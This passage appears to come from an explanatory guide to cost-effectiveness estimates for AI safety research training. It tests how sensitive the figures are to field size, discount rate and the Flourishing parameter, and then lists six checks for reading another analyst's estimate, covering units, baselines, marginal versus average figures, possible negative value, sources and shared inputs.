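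| Length of a career | 5 to 40 years | $0.5 million to $4.3 million | Not used | 8 |
| Chance of equal harm | 0% to 30% | $1.1 million to $2.7 million | $29 million to $74 million | 2.5 |

The Center's weights for research topics might rank higher than all of these, because switching between two plausible views about relevance can change a programme's QARYs by a factor of a thousand. Part of that change would cancel out if the analyst also rescored the rest of the field's work.

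Field size matters most for the high rate, because its figure of 350 people is so old. With the 1,100 people counted in September 2025, the cost rises from $1.1 million to $3.4 million per basis point, which still meets the ambitious bar. It would no longer do so if the field had more than about 1,760 people, which may already be the case. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* noticed that its counts for past years were much higher than the same analyst's earlier ones, and suggested that the latest count might also be too low for the same reason. The commenter thought the true number might be 50% to 100% higher, which would mean 1,650 to 2,200 people and a cost of $5.1 million to $6.8 million per basis point. The analyst replied that some of the increase came from a new method, which assumes that each organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded. That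 assumption inflates the counts for earlier years but not the latest one.

The table's discount-rate estimates treat all the students' research as happening eight years from now, as in the earlier discounting example. Lowering the rate from 20% to zero raises the estimate from 19 QARYs to 113, and raising it to 30% lowers the estimate to 6.5. With no discount, the course passes the ambitious bar even at the low conversion rate. The true effect of a low discount rate would be larger, because students can go on doing research for decades after a PhD. An analyst who thinks research becomes 20% *more* valuable each year would credit the course with nearly 500 QARYs.

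Lowering Flourishing from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the course's final value to a tenth but doesn't change its cost per basis point, so it can't affect whether the course passes either bar. The change would matter if the funder were comparing the course with a project to improve the future's quality, because a project that raises Flourishing by a fixed number of points would keep its full value.

### Reading somebody else's estimate

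Someone who saw only "$1.1 million per basis point" would miss most of the problems with this estimate. A reader can find many of them with a few checks.

1. Write out the unit of every number, including what kind of year it counts and over what period it measures risk. In one online discussion, someone credited each new researcher with ten QARYs at a cost of $30,000, which makes 333 per million dollars, and thought this was similar to the Center's result for MLSS. That result is 19. Units of risk cause similar trouble. As *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* points out, removing a basis point of cumulative risk is a much greater achievement than removing one from the risk in a single century. If humanity has only a one-in-ten chance of surviving all later centuries, a basis point off this century's risk takes just a tenth of a basis point off the cumulative risk.

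2. Find the baseline. The 19 QARYs already exclude what the students would have done without the course, but nothing in the estimate allows for another funder paying for it. A 30% chance of that would remove 30% of the benefit. Check the starting level of risk too: the returns curve removes up to 20 percentage points, so it makes no sense for anyone who thinks the total risk is 10%.

3. Ask whether each figure is marginal or average. This estimate mixes them, since the 19 QARYs and the low rate are averages but the 49 microdooms are marginal.

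4. Look for a way the answer could be negative. If the model has no input for harm, the analyst has assumed that there is none. The value of survival can also change sign. MacAskill counts the risk of astronomical suffering under Flourishing, so someone who expects enough suffering could put Flourishing below zero, and lowering the risk of extinction would then make things worse.

5. Trace each conversion rate back to a person, a method and a date. The date of publication may not help: *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026, but Sempere introduces it as "very old work". Some inputs have no source at all, like the ten-year career used here.

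6. When an estimate agrees with a benchmark, check whether they share inputs. A quick test is to multiply a shared input by ten. If both figures change by the same factor, as the course and ordinary research do when the field's past achievement changes, their agreement is no evidence about that input.
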